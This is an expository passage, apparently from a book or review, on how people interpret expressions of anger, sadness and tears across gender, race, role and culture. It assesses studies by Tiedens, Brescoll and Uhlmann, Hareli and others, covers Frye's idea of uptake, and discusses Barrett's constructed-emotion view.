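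None of these studies included a man who expressed no emotion, so they can't show whether anger raised a man's status or sadness lowered it. Porat and Levy Paluck ran four larger experiments, with 3,852 participants altogether, and included this comparison in one of them. They gave participants written scenarios and asked how much status, power, independence and respect the worker deserved.

| Scenario | Status that participants gave the angry worker |
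|---|---|
| A colleague breaks a rule by opening a laptop in a meeting | Lower than the sad worker (5.58 against 6.37 out of 11) |
| The same meeting, with an unemotional worker added | Lower than both the sad and the unemotional worker |
| A job applicant recalls a colleague whose private errand cost them a client | Not reliably different from the sad applicant |
| A job applicant recalls losing a client because of traffic | Lower than the sad applicant |

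In the first and third experiments, participants thought the angry worker already had a higher position, but they didn't give the worker more status for being angry in either one. An expression can evidently make someone seem important without convincing others that they should be. Porat and Levy Paluck also overstate their findings when they write that participants consistently judged angry workers less competent. They found this in the laptop scenario but not in the one where a colleague's errand had lost the client.

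The strength of the anger may explain part of the conflict with Tiedens. Tiedens's applicant simply said he had felt angry, while Porat and Levy Paluck's applicant remembered frowning, narrowing his eyes and raising his voice. They cite Gaertig and colleagues, who found that mild anger brought status but intense anger did not. The cause of the anger also seems to matter, since participants didn't penalise anger at a colleague who had clearly done wrong.

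In *The Surprising Power of Sadness*, Aungle compared anger, sadness and no emotion towards a co-worker who wasn't doing his share. For men in the second study, both emotions led to higher status ratings than no emotion, by 0.98 points for anger and 0.72 for sadness. Anger also lowered their likeability by one point, while sadness had no reliable effect on it. These results also seem to conflict with Porat and Levy Paluck's, but the no-emotion conditions may have differed. Porat and Levy Paluck's unemotional worker still asked the colleague to turn off the laptop, and a calm request may raise status when saying nothing does not.

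### Anger from women

In *Can an angry woman get ahead?* (2008), Brescoll and Uhlmann repeated the comparison with both men and women. Participants again gave more status to men who expressed anger in a professional setting than to men who expressed sadness. Both male and female participants gave angry women less status than angry men, whether the angry person was a trainee or a chief executive. In the first study, participants suggested a salary of almost $38,000 for the angry man and about $23,500 for the angry woman.

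Participants tended to explain the woman's anger by her character and the man's by his circumstances. When Brescoll and Uhlmann gave an outside reason for the anger, the gap between men and women disappeared, which suggests that observers had relied on a stereotype when they weren't given a reason. But in 2009, Barrett and Bliss-Moreau reported that people who saw emotional faces with a reason for each emotion were still more likely to call the women emotional and say the men were having a bad day.

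Experiments on juries and lawyers also found that expressing anger put women at a disadvantage. In 2015, Salerno and Peter-Hagene had participants discuss a murder case by computer with five other jurors, whose comments the researchers had written in advance. Four agreed with the participant and one held out. Participants became less confident in their own verdict when an angry holdout had a man's name, but more confident when the holdout made the same angry argument under a woman's name. Salerno and other colleagues later found that delivering a closing argument angrily made people more willing to hire a male lawyer but less willing to hire a female one.

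Later workplace studies often did not find the penalty. In Porat and Levy Paluck's first three experiments, the worker's gender made no reliable difference. In the fourth, participants gave the angry man the least status (5.89) and gave the angry woman (6.45) nearly as much as the sad woman (6.65). *Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women's Workplace Anger* (McCormick-Huhn and Shields, 2021) reports four studies in which 1,095 people read illustrated stories about a worker who got angry about a reassignment. The stories were deliberately unclear about the reason for the reassignment. Participants rated angry women more favourably than angry White men.

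McCormick-Huhn and Shields collected their data in early 2018, when the #MeToo movement had made women's anger at work a major news story. Participants' ratings depended on how closely they followed the news and whether they thought opportunities at work differ for men and women. This fits the idea that #MeToo changed how people interpreted the anger, but the researchers turned to this explanation only after their first study failed to produce the expected result, and they had no ratings from before the movement.

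The penalty still exists in some places. In Indonesia, Adiati and Anindito's *Who Respects an Angry Woman* (2022) found support for Brescoll and Uhlmann's findings on competence and on how people explain women's anger. Porat and Levy Paluck's participants still rated anger at work as more masculine than feminine (3.83 versus 2.83 out of 7) and sadness as more feminine than masculine (3.80 versus 2.69), even though they rarely judged the individual man and woman differently.

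The evidence doesn't support a general rule that anger raises men's status and lowers women's. Porat and Levy Paluck note that the early studies were small and that some researchers who failed to repeat the results never published their findings. The scenarios also differed in how strong the anger was, who had caused it and what participants had to decide, so women could face a penalty for anger in a jury room even if they face none in a job interview.

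### Race

In the best-known experiments on race and facial anger, published in 2003, Hugenberg and Bodenhausen showed White Americans computer-generated faces that changed gradually from hostile to friendly, and asked them to say when the hostility had gone. Participants who scored higher on a test of implicit prejudice saw hostility last longer on Black faces, but not on White ones. When the faces changed from friendly to hostile, higher-scoring participants saw the hostility appear sooner on Black faces. This is a clear case of misreading, because the Black and White faces changed in the same way and the judgments varied with the observer's prejudice.

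Observers may also judge the anger differently once they have recognised it. Porat and Levy Paluck cite unpublished work by Banks in which only racially prejudiced White men judged angry Black men more negatively than angry White men.

Studies disagree about whether Black women lose status for acting dominant. *Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?* (Livingston and colleagues, 2012) found that White women and Black men lost status when they were domineering towards an employee instead of supportive, but Black women did not. *Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,996 people and found that Black women lost status just as White women and men did. The newer study is the better guide because its sample was much larger. Both experiments studied dominance, which may or may not include anger.

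McCormick-Huhn and Shields found that their participants preferred an angry Black woman to an angry White man. The two people differed in both race and gender, and the comparison didn't include a Black woman who wasn't angry. As Porat and Levy Paluck point out, it therefore can't show whether the angry woman's anger helped her or just did her no harm.

### How people explain tears

Tears often prompt people to help. In 2021, Zickfeld and colleagues showed 7,007 people in 41 countries photographs of faces with or without digitally added tears. Participants were about half a standard deviation more willing to support the people with tears. They also saw the tearful people as warmer and more helpless, which may explain why they were more willing to support them.

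Looking helpless is less useful to someone who wants others to trust their judgment. Van de Ven and colleagues found in 2017 that people saw tearful individuals as warmer but less competent. Seeing them as warmer made people more inclined to approach them, but seeing them as less competent made people more inclined to avoid them. A nurse who cries with a patient's family may therefore seem kind, while a surgeon who cries before an operation may worry them.

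People may judge men more harshly than women for crying at work. In *The meaning of tears*, Fischer, Eagly and Oosterwijk found that people judged a man who cried at work to be more emotional and less competent than a woman who did, but not when the crying concerned a personal relationship. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply saw women as more emotional. Observers don't expect a man to cry at work, so they may take his tears as a sign that something is wrong with him.

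Observers can still judge women harshly for crying at work. Elsbach and Bechky (2018) studied observers' accounts of professional women crying at work and found that observers had firm ideas about when a woman might reasonably cry. When the tears fitted these ideas, for example because the woman had a serious problem at home, observers attributed them to her situation. Otherwise, they were likely to call her weak, unprofessional or manipulative. A manager who sees an employee cry in a performance review may therefore react very differently after learning that her father is in hospital, because the manager can now attribute the tears to that rather than to weakness or manipulation.

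Observers bring similar expectations to sadness without tears. Hess and Hareli (2017) report in *The Social Signal Value of Emotions* that people expect a man whose car has been vandalised to be angry but a woman to be sad, unless the researchers describe her as very dominant. Such expectations even affect how people interpret a baby's crying. Hess, Adams and Kleck describe a 1980 study in which children as young as five tended to call a crying baby "mad" if they thought it was a boy, but not if they thought it was a girl. An adult may look for what annoyed a baby they think is angry, but pick up one they think is sad.

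Quiet sadness may harm a worker's standing less than crying does. In the laptop scenario, participants gave the sad worker about as much status as the unemotional one and saw the sad worker as no less warm, although they thought sadness was a less appropriate reaction. At the software company that Tiedens studied, sadness was unrelated to pay or promotion, but colleagues tended to see people who showed it often as giving more social support (a correlation of 0.40). Perhaps people confide in a colleague who is sometimes sad, or people who listen to others' troubles look sad more often.

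### Role information and stereotypes

Knowing a person's role can help an observer interpret an expression of emotion. Observers can reasonably assume that a receptionist's smile is weak evidence of her mood if her job requires her to smile, or that an angry judge can impose penalties that an angry spectator can't. These assumptions concern what the role demands or permits, and people can check them. Hess says that information about norms and events often helps observers, while stereotypes usually mislead them.

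An accurate belief about a role can still lead to the wrong conclusion. According to Hess and Hareli, people rated the same facial expression as less intensely emotional when they thought the person was a surgeon, because they expected surgeons to control their feelings. But if surgeons do hold back, a surgeon's slight frown should indicate stronger feeling, like a raised voice from a father who is usually quiet. Participants were rating the expression, not the feeling behind it, so they may not have underestimated the feeling. Someone who used such a rating to judge how upset the surgeon is probably would underestimate it.

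*The Anger Gap* cites evidence that women show less anger than they feel. If so, a woman's irritated look may deserve more attention than her colleagues give it, and her silence is poor evidence that she is content.

Hess, Adams and Kleck tested whether observers misread women's faces by giving androgynous faces a man's or a woman's hairstyle while keeping the expression the same. People rated sadness and fear as more intense on the apparent women. Because the expressions were identical, the difference must have come from the observers. This fits the common stereotype that women are more expressive than men, a belief that Brescoll (2016) notes is often two to four times as strong as other common beliefs about gender differences.

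Unexpectedly, participants also rated anger as more intense on the apparent women, and happiness as less intense. Hess, Adams and Kleck suggest that heavy brows and a square jaw, which are more common in men, resemble features of an angry face. Once the faces no longer differed in these ways, the usual tendency to see men as angrier reversed. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Plate, Woodard and Pollak's *Model gender influences emotion categorization*, 84 adults also needed less visible anger to call a face angry when it belonged to a real woman. People may notice a woman's anger sooner because they expect her to smile, although neither experiment tested this.

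Hess, Adams and Kleck warn that health professionals may diagnose depression too readily in older patients because the corners of their eyes and mouths sag.

People can also understand an expression correctly and still apply a double standard. A colleague may know exactly why a woman is angry and still think less of her because he believes women ought to be gentle. Explaining her anger won't change his opinion, but it might change the opinion of a colleague who had assumed she was bad-tempered. Brescoll and Uhlmann's finding that an outside reason for the anger removed the gap is therefore better evidence of a mistaken explanation than of a double standard.

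### Does anger need others to take it seriously?

In her 1983 essay "A Note on Anger", the philosopher Marilyn Frye describes a woman who snapped at a garage attendant for interfering with her carburettor. He called her a "crazy bitch", which changed the subject from what he was doing to whether she was sane.

Frye says the attendant refused to give the woman's anger *uptake*, a term from the theory of speech acts. A person can't make a bet alone, because somebody else has to treat the words as a bet. Frye thinks anger at another person is similar. To be angry, and not just annoyed, the woman must think the attendant has wrongly got in her way. Her anger therefore implies that the car is her business and that he ought to respect what she wants to do with it. For her anger to succeed as a claim, he has to treat it as one, even if he then argues that he was right.

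People give anger uptake, meaning they take it seriously as anger, only where they think the person has standing to be angry. Frye argues that a woman can get uptake more easily when she is angry as a mother or on behalf of others than when she is angry for herself, particularly about something men regard as theirs. A teacher who brushes aside a mother's complaint about how she was treated may listen carefully when she complains about how her child was treated. Frye concludes that women can learn what others take them to be by noticing where their anger does and doesn't get uptake.

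PsyPost's *Women face backlash when expressing anger about gender inequality* describes two recent studies that came close to testing this. The 481 participants read about a fictional political candidate, Sarah Wilson, who discussed gender inequality without anger, with anger, or with anger on behalf of women and girls in her community. She faced a backlash when she was angry, and expressing anger on behalf of others only partly reduced it. This gives Frye's idea limited support, though a voter can take a candidate's anger seriously and still prefer someone else.

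Refused uptake can change what anger means or only what it achieves, depending on whether the other person recognises its demand. If the attendant understands that the woman wants him to leave the carburettor alone and carries on anyway, his refusal affects only what her anger achieves. In the experiments on appeals, people likewise saw that an angry person wanted them to comply while feeling less inclined to do so. But if the attendant sees only a crazy woman, he doesn't notice any claim about the car. The social meaning of her anger has changed for him because he takes it to be about her mind and not his conduct.

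The woman's own meaning need not change in either case. If her anger needed uptake to mean anything, there would have been nothing for the attendant to misunderstand, and she couldn't complain that he had misunderstood her. Her friend in the passenger seat may also have understood her. It seems that she expressed a claim, but the attendant prevented it from working as one between the two of them.

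In her 1994 article "Being Dismissed", the philosopher Sue Campbell argues that people form their feelings partly by expressing them to others who help to interpret them. On this view, a woman may begin by saying that something at work bothers her, and come to see it as an injustice only as a friend asks questions. If everyone tells her that she is being emotional, she may never come to see it that way.

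Campbell argues that when people call a woman "bitter", they stop discussing the injuries she is angry about and start criticising how she dwells on them. She may have to repeat the complaint because nobody listened the first time, and people then treat the repetition as evidence of bitterness. Campbell makes a good case that dismissal can change a feeling over months or years. The argument is less convincing for the woman at the garage, who knew what she was angry about before the attendant replied.

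Supportive comments about a person's anger may influence onlookers more than dismissive ones. In McCormick-Huhn and Shields's studies, a bystander in the story sometimes commented on the worker's anger. Dismissive comments rarely changed participants' opinion of the worker, while supportive ones tended to improve it. However, participants could see the whole episode, and the bystander was only a drawn character. A real employee whose colleagues keep telling her to calm down has less reason to trust her own view.

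Most experiments on status can't settle Frye's question, because a participant who gives a woman a low salary or status rating may not have noticed her complaint, or may have understood it and disagreed. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking participants what she was objecting to, whether she was right and what they thought of her, in that order. If people described a man's complaint accurately but answered the same question about a woman by describing her temperament, their refusal of uptake would have changed what they took her anger to mean.

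## How norms and culture set what an expression counts as

If someone thinks less of an angry woman because they believe women should be gentle, they are applying a norm. People have many other norms about emotion, including when to cry, how loudly to complain and whom to look in the eye.

Some of these norms are *display rules*, which govern what emotions a person shows. The term is associated with Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. A flight attendant who smiles at a passenger she dislikes is following a display rule, and so is a tennis player who smiles after losing. *Feeling rules* concern what a person ought to feel. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild, who studied flight attendants, argued that people try to change what they feel as well as what they show. The attendant may tell herself that a rude passenger is only frightened of flying, and if this calms her, her smile no longer hides any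 anger.

Norms also change what observers infer from an expression. The attendant is expected to smile, as a receptionist is, so her smile reveals little about her mood. But if she scowls, a passenger will probably notice and wonder what has happened.

### Tears and dry eyes at a funeral

At a funeral where custom requires relatives to weep, a niece's tears reveal little about what she feels. She may be heartbroken, or she may hardly have known her uncle. If she doesn't weep, somebody may ask whether they had quarrelled.

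Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of relatives at such funerals are grieving, and that 95% of the grieving relatives weep, compared with 90% of the others. The niece's tears then raise the chance that she is grieving only from 70% to 71%, while dry eyes lower it to 54%. Dry eyes are stronger evidence, but a guest who took them to mean that she was not grieving would still be wrong more than half the time. In Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, the prosecutor at a murder trial uses the fact that the accused did not cry at his mother's funeral as evidence against him.

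The guests also need to know which custom the niece is following. If she grew up among people who expect mourners to stay composed, her dry eyes may be a mark of respect.

When a niece weeps at her uncle's funeral because custom requires it, her tears still show that she counts herself as family and honours him. Where families hire mourners, guests can take the wailing as a tribute to the dead without thinking the mourners are sad.

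People can also sincerely mean what custom requires them to express. In *Condoned or Condemned*, Boiger, Mesquita and colleagues (2013) quote an American teacher in Japan who complained online about a staff room sign reminding pupils to say "I'm being rude" when they came in. The teacher thought that forcing pupils to apologise made the words empty. A Japanese woman replied that people in Japan consider it shameful to cause someone trouble. Boiger and colleagues suggest that the sign reminds pupils to express a humility they already feel. The apology alone doesn't show whether a particular pupil feels it.

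### Learning a norm from other people's anger

A newcomer can sometimes work out a custom from how people react when somebody breaks it. Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess (2015), in *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, tested this with 1,135 people in Germany, Israel, Greece and the United States. Participants imagined being guests at the tea ceremony of an old charitable order and saw three photographs for eight seconds each. In the first two, different members held the cup the same way while drinking tea, and the others looked on calmly. In the third, a member held the cup differently, and the onlookers looked angry, sad or neutral.

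Participants then described how they or an acquaintance should behave to fit in with the group. They also rated, from 0 to 6, how much the group saw the last drinker as breaking a norm. The average was 3.82 when the onlookers looked angry, 3.17 when they looked sad and 2.24 when they looked neutral. Appraisal theorists would expect this order. The more anger participants saw, the better they described the custom. Seeing more sadness made them more likely to think that something was wrong, but no better at saying what it was.

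| Country | Participants | Anger seen in the angry faces | Described the custom correctly (all expressions) | Better sign of a broken norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 261 | More | 48% | Anger |
| Israel | 149 | More | 30% | Anger |
| United States | 452 | Less | 29% | Anger |
| Greece | 273 | Less | 15% | No reliable difference |

Earlier research had suggested that Germans and Israelis accept displays of anger more readily than Americans and Greeks do. In the experiment, the Germans and Israelis also saw more anger in the same moderately angry faces. In a previous study, Greeks had judged spontaneous expressions of anger less accurately than Germans did. Researchers call the norms behind such differences *decoding rules*. On this account, people are worse at recognising an expression their culture discourages, at least when it is subtle. A German might take a colleague's slight scowl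 as a complaint, while an American might think the colleague was indifferent.

The Greek participants saw relatively more anger in the sad and neutral faces, so they were not simply choosing lower numbers for everything. But Hareli and colleagues did not measure which norms each participant held. They also recruited participants differently, for example through a laboratory in Israel and a website for paid online tasks in the United States. Germans described the custom correctly much more often than Israelis, although the two groups saw similar amounts of anger in the angry faces. The researchers suggest that Germans may pay more attention to norms in general.

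The experiment also gives some support to the reasoning about funerals. 40% of participants correctly described the custom when it was to hold the cup with both hands, which is unusual in all four countries, but only 21% did when it was to use one hand. Hareli and colleagues quote an earlier observation that behaviour that follows a norm is "unremarkable".

### Too little anger and too much

Many workplaces allow some anger but not much. *Crossing the line(s)* (Geddes and Callister, 2007) describes two thresholds. Anger crosses the *expression threshold* when a person communicates it instead of suppressing it. It crosses the *impropriety threshold* when the display breaks the organisation's norms.

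An employee whose anger stays below the first threshold may be furious that a colleague takes credit for her work without saying so, and the colleague then has no reason to stop. If she tells him sharply, he learns that she thinks he has treated her unfairly. If she screams at him in front of a client, people may talk about the screaming and forget what he did. Fradera (2011), in *What's the best way to deal with flare-ups of anger at work?*, points out that an organisation can suffer from too little anger as well as too much.

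The upper threshold depends on the observers as well as the loudness of the voice. Cheshin (2020), in *The Impact of Non-normative Displays of Emotion in the Workplace*, says people judge an expression by whether it is the right emotion, whether it is strong enough but not too strong, and whether it suits the person and the situation. An employee who smiles happily while a customer complains shows the wrong emotion. Cheshin also cites research that found a wider gap between the two thresholds for supervisors.

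The evidence for harm above the upper threshold is mixed. Stickney and Geddes (2005), in *An Empirical Examination of the Dual Threshold Model of Anger Expression*, asked people about incidents at work. Expressing anger was associated with better outcomes than staying silent, but the results only partly supported the prediction that excessive anger would do harm. Lindebaum, Jordan and Morris (2015), in *Symmetrical and asymmetrical outcomes of leader anger expression*, interviewed 20 people in the British army about angry leaders. Some anger above the threshold still seemed productive to them, particularly in tasks such as combat.

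One might object that if soldiers accept shouting in combat, it hasn't crossed their threshold at all. Lindebaum and colleagues partly answer this by separating an organisation's rules from the norms a group shares. A sergeant's outburst could break the army's rules but be normal in the unit. To test the model fairly, researchers would need to ask observers what anger they consider improper before finding out what it achieved. Otherwise they could explain any bad outcome by calling the anger improper.

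### Rank and anger in Korea, Japan and the United States

Whether anger counts as appropriate can also depend on the angry person's rank, and higher rank can make anger seem more appropriate in one country and less appropriate in another. In *Angry leaders and coworkers*, Hong, Moon and colleagues (2024) gave employees of a Korean multinational a story about K, an executive who loses an important deal because his secretary forgot to bring the contract. K angrily yells at the secretary. In another version, he yells at a co-worker of equal rank. Participants rated how appropriate the anger was, from 1 to 7.

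| Whom K yells at | Americans | Koreans or Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate (first study) | 3.60 | 4.19 (Koreans) |
| Subordinate (second study) | 3.81 | 4.37 (Japanese) |
| Co-worker (second study) | 4.24 | 3.67 (Japanese) |

The national groups didn't differ reliably in how angry they thought K was, but they disagreed about whether he should have shown his anger, which supports the middle claim. However, participants learned from the story that K was angry, so they had no face or voice to interpret.

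Hong and colleagues also ran an online experiment about hiring. Koreans rated a job applicant as more effective if he had once yelled at a subordinate than if he had yelled at a co-worker (4.14 against 3.84). Americans did the opposite (4.72 against 5.06).

The Koreans and Japanese did not clearly approve of K's outburst at his secretary. They rated him higher than the Americans did, but their ratings were close to the middle of the scale, and they did not think he was an effective leader. All three studies also used the same scenario, a lost deal. People might judge K differently if he had shouted at someone for arriving late, or if they had known why he shouted. A Korean manager might shout to restore order and not realise that American staff think he has lost control of himself.

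Surveys also suggest that rank affects who shows anger. In *Social Status and Anger Expression*, Park, Kitayama and colleagues (2013) analysed how often 1,054 American and 1,027 Japanese adults reported doing things such as slamming doors or saying nasty things when angry. The table shows how strongly these reports correlated with two measures of status.

| | Education and occupation | Where they placed themselves in their community |
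|---|---|---|
| Americans | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Japanese | 0.15 | −0.02 |

Park and colleagues conclude that anger mainly vents frustration in the United States and displays authority in Japan. They found that Americans who thought they had low standing reported showing more anger, and that frustration statistically explained the link. In Japan, people with more education and better jobs reported showing more anger, and their authority to make decisions at work statistically explained that link.

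The correlations are too small for an observer to infer much about any one person. Even the largest one accounts for only about 2% of the differences between people. The American result seems to conflict with Sloan's survey, in which high-status workers were more likely to report showing anger. But Sloan studied anger at work, while Park's team asked about anger in general and not about its targets. A man with little power might keep quiet in front of his manager but slam the door at home.

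High rank in Japan doesn't seem to excuse every display of emotion. According to the review *Self- and Other-Orientation in High Rank*, Japanese people are less likely than Americans to agree that power lets people display any emotion they want.

### Deference among the Awlad 'Ali

Subordinates also have expressions that suit their position. The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod lived with the Awlad 'Ali, a Bedouin people in Egypt. Her book *Veiled Sentiments* (1986) describes *hasham*, which means both a feeling of shame, shyness or embarrassment and the modest behaviour that goes with it. People mostly feel hasham in front of particular people, usually those with authority over them.

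A young man may show hasham by sitting stiffly in front of his father, saying little, avoiding his eyes and not smoking. Women veil in front of many older men, but not in front of men who are their family's clients, whatever their age. When a respected man enters a room of talkative women and noisy children, everyone falls silent. A visitor unfamiliar with hasham might take the lowered eyes and silence for sadness, or think the man had just scolded the women and children.

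People who know the custom can see the social order in this behaviour. One newly married woman began by asking her husband's young kinswomen who showed hasham to whom, so she could learn everyone's rank and how she should behave. Between equals, the same restraint suggests distance. When a guest stops eating, the hostess asks whether she is holding back out of hasham, and the guest always denies it.

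As with weeping at a funeral, a person can show hasham without feeling it. Abu-Lughod thinks this makes little difference, because modest behaviour acknowledges the other person's position either way. But the weaker person must show it voluntarily, which lets dependants defer to their superiors and keep their honour. A girl who argues with her elders gets a reputation for being wilful, and people blame her parents for indulging her.

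Abu-Lughod once felt dizzy and sick while visiting an unfamiliar household, and attributed this to strain. When she described the symptoms to the people she lived with, they said she had felt hasham. This fits the theory of constructed emotion, since they categorised her sensations using a concept of their own. It doesn't show that the concept changed what she felt, and a basic emotion theorist could say they had simply recognised her embarrassment.

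### Situations that make people angry or ashamed

Situations that provoke a given emotion may also be more common in some countries than in others. Boiger and colleagues expected Americans, who tend to value independence, to encourage situations that make people angry and to avoid those that make people ashamed. They expected the reverse in Japan, where people tend to value harmony and paying attention to their own faults.

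In their first study, 86 American and 77 Japanese students read 40 short descriptions of real events, half from each country, that had made students angry or ashamed. Participants rated how likely the students they knew were to experience each event and how likely it was to make them angry or ashamed, both from 0 to 6. The table shows how much the rated likelihood of an event changed with each extra point of anger or shame.

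| | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.22 | −0.09 |
| Shame | −0.05 | +0.04 |

Americans thought the events most likely to make people angry were more common, while Japanese students thought they were less common. For shame, the pattern was reversed but much weaker. Neither country's result was statistically significant, although the difference between them was.

These are beliefs about how common the events are, and they may be wrong. In a preliminary study, the same researchers asked 53 American and 50 Japanese students to report their emotions four times a day for a week. Among the episodes that involved other people, the Americans reported 31 of anger and 9 of shame, and the Japanese reported 35 of anger and 6 of shame. The differences were not reliable. Japanese students may meet fewer infuriating situations, or they may only think such situations are unusual. Either way,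 they might be slower than Americans to interpret an ambiguous frown as anger.

In a second study, 160 other students sorted the same events into groups, and the researchers combined the two studies to see which kinds of event provoked the strongest emotions. Most of the differences they had predicted for anger did not appear. Americans and Japanese both found offences by people close to them more infuriating than offences by strangers. The differences in shame were clearer. Americans found it most shameful when others exposed a personal flaw, while Japanese students found it most shameful to lose face through their own actions.

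In *Beyond Essentialism*, Boiger, Ceulemans and colleagues (2018) looked for different kinds of anger and shame. They asked 928 students in the United States, Japan and Belgium how they would appraise 15 imagined situations and what they would want to do. The answers about anger fell into two patterns, one common in Japan and the other in the United States and Belgium. Those about shame fell into three, each most common in a different country.

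Students' country correctly predicted their pattern of anger 72.3% of the time and their pattern of shame 74.0% of the time. Gender, personality and social class predicted these patterns much less well or not at all. Still, predictions based on country alone were wrong about anger for more than a quarter of students.

### Do norms only hide the emotion?

A basic emotion theorist can object that anger is the same everywhere but people in some places hide it more. This would explain why Japanese respondents reported showing slightly less anger than Americans, and why Japanese people with authority reported showing more than those without it. The surveys also give the objection some direct support, because frustration and anger were linked about as strongly in one country as in the other. A young Bedouin who falls silent when his father enters may likewise be hiding ordinary annoyance.

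Masking cannot directly explain why participants at the imaginary tea ceremony saw different amounts of anger, because they looked at the same photographs. It might explain the result indirectly, if people who seldom see open anger get less practice at recognising it. Masking also cannot explain the disagreement about K, because he yelled at his secretary in every country's version of the story. But a basic emotion theorist can easily accept that disagreement, since people may recognise the same emotion and judge it by different norms.

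The patterns of anger and shame are harder to explain by masking, because the students reported appraisals and what they would want to do. They would have had to hide a universal form of anger on a questionnaire as well as on their faces, which is possible, particularly if they answered as they thought they ought to feel. A norm may also have affected the feeling itself, as a feeling rule would. The patterns count against the idea that norms *only* hide emotion. They count less clearly against the idea of a shared core, because basic emotion theorists allow for variation within an emotion.

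Health data also suggest that open anger may be part of something different in the United States and Japan. In *Expression of anger and ill health in two cultures*, Park, Kitayama and colleagues (2015) found that Americans who expressed more anger had more biological signs of health risk, such as inflammation, while Japanese people who expressed more anger had fewer. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for social status and how much negative emotion people reported. If norms only reduced how much anger people show, there would be no obvious reason for the link to reverse. But the study was observational, so the Japanese people who expressed more anger may have been healthier for other reasons, such as having more control over their work.

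### Differences within a country

The contrast between East and West also hides differences among Western countries. Boiger, De Deyne and Mesquita compared the United States and Belgium in *Emotions in "the world"* (2013). Americans thought situations that caused shame were less common, while Dutch-speaking Belgians thought they were more common. The researchers suggest that shame is more useful in Belgium because it shows concern for other people's opinions, and Belgians put more weight on equality while Americans value individual success. Yet in the 2018 study, American and Belgian students mostly had the same pattern of anger.

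People within a country also differ in how closely they feel tied to others. *Self-Construals, Anger Regulation, and Life Satisfaction in the United States and Japan* predicts that Americans who feel closely tied to others will express less anger, because they want to keep the peace. An observer who knows that an American hates quarrels should probably rely on that more than on the person's nationality.

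Even people who share a norm may not apply it consistently. Awlad 'Ali mothers scold daughters who talk back, because a modest girl should obey her elders. But when some of the older women discussed the camp's adolescent girls, they agreed that only the three most assertive were worth anything. The mother of one of these three girls said with some pride that she had been just as wilful.

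## Whether expressions have any meaning of their own

Custom can change who scowls, when they scowl and how others judge them for it. Basic emotion theorists can accept this and still hold that a scowl is, other things being equal, a sign of anger. Barrett rejects that view and defends the strong claim that no expression has emotional meaning apart from context.

### Barrett's argument

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

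1. People express the same emotion in many ways. An angry person may scowl, but more often does something else.
2. People make the same movement for many reasons. They scowl when they are concentrating, have heartburn or hear a bad pun.
3. The classic studies, in which people agreed about isolated faces, contained context that nobody had noticed: a short list of words, repeated trials, and faces that researchers had chosen to fit their theory.
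4. When researchers remove these constraints, people find many different meanings in the same face, and some of these meanings have nothing to do with emotion.
5. A facial movement therefore probably has no emotional meaning by itself, and gets its meaning from its relation to all the other signals present, including those in the observer's brain.

Barrett compares this to signaling between neurons. The same activity in one neuron counts as a motor signal when a motor neuron receives it and as a sensory signal when a sensory neuron does, so nobody could tell which it was by examining the activity alone.

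### How a brain could give a scowl its meaning

On Barrett's theory, the past experiences that a brain uses to predict and categorise signals need not look or sound alike. When an employee who has sent out the wrong figures is waiting outside the manager's office, for example, their brain may draw on a telling-off at school and a quarrel with a landlord, which have in common only that the employee wanted to avoid trouble.

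When the door opens, the signals from the manager's face and the employee's own body match some past experiences better than others. The employee sees an angry manager if the signals best match experiences of anger, or somebody concentrating if they best match times when the manager was reading small print.

The manager's brain produces the scowl by the same process. The two people understand each other if their brains construct similar meanings, which they can do because people in the same culture learn similar categories. Words help children learn these categories. A child who hears adults call both a shouting father and a silent mother "angry" can learn to group the two, although they look nothing alike. Barrett also thinks nobody has a single prototype for an emotion. A person may have one prototype for fear of a bee sting and another for fear of rejection by a lover.

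This account explains how people could see anger in a scowl even if scowls had no built-in meaning, but it doesn't show that they have none. A brain that works by prediction could still have evolved to treat a scowl as better evidence of anger than of joy. The case that expressions have no meaning of their own therefore depends on how people move their faces and what others see in those movements.

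### How often angry people scowl

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on whether observers can tell what people feel from their facial movements. An observer who takes a scowl as a sign of anger is relying on two things:

- **Reliability:** how consistently people scowl when they are angry.
- **Specificity:** how far scowling is limited to anger. It is low if people also scowl when they are sad, puzzled or hungry.

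Barrett reports that angry people in experiments made at least part of the standard scowl about 35% of the time. Suppose that, before seeing a colleague's face, you think there is a 10% chance he is angry. The table uses the 35% figure and invented rates of scowling in people who aren't angry.

| How often people scowl when not angry | Chance that a scowling colleague is angry |
|---|---|
| 35% | 10% |
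| 15% | 21% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 1% | 80% |

Reliability is the same in every row, but a scowl is worthless as evidence of anger in the first row and very good evidence in the last. Most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion, so nobody knows which row is closest to everyday life. In Barrett and Le Mau's study of actors, about half of the scowls came in scenarios of some other emotion. This is only a partial answer, because all the scenarios were dramatic and the study doesn't show how often people scowl in ordinary situations.

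In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, an emotion and its full predicted expression occurred together 13% of the time, or 23% when partial expressions were counted. The correlation between how strongly people reported feeling an emotion and how strongly they showed its predicted expression averaged 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

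Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and think it would have been larger if the meta-analysis had not left out some relevant studies, such as those that followed changes within the same person. Barrett replies that even when an effect is large by the standards of psychology, an observer can still make many mistakes.

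Both sides are partly right because they are asking different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and expressions are linked, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation. An employee who relied on a manager's expression to decide whether to avoid the manager would often be wrong.

The figures also depend on how researchers decided that somebody was angry. Barrett and Adolphs's team found no bodily measure that identifies anger, since an angry person's blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore usually ask participants what they feel, or assume that a film clip or an insult has made them angry. If the clip only bored people, researchers can't learn anything about anger from the absence of scowls.

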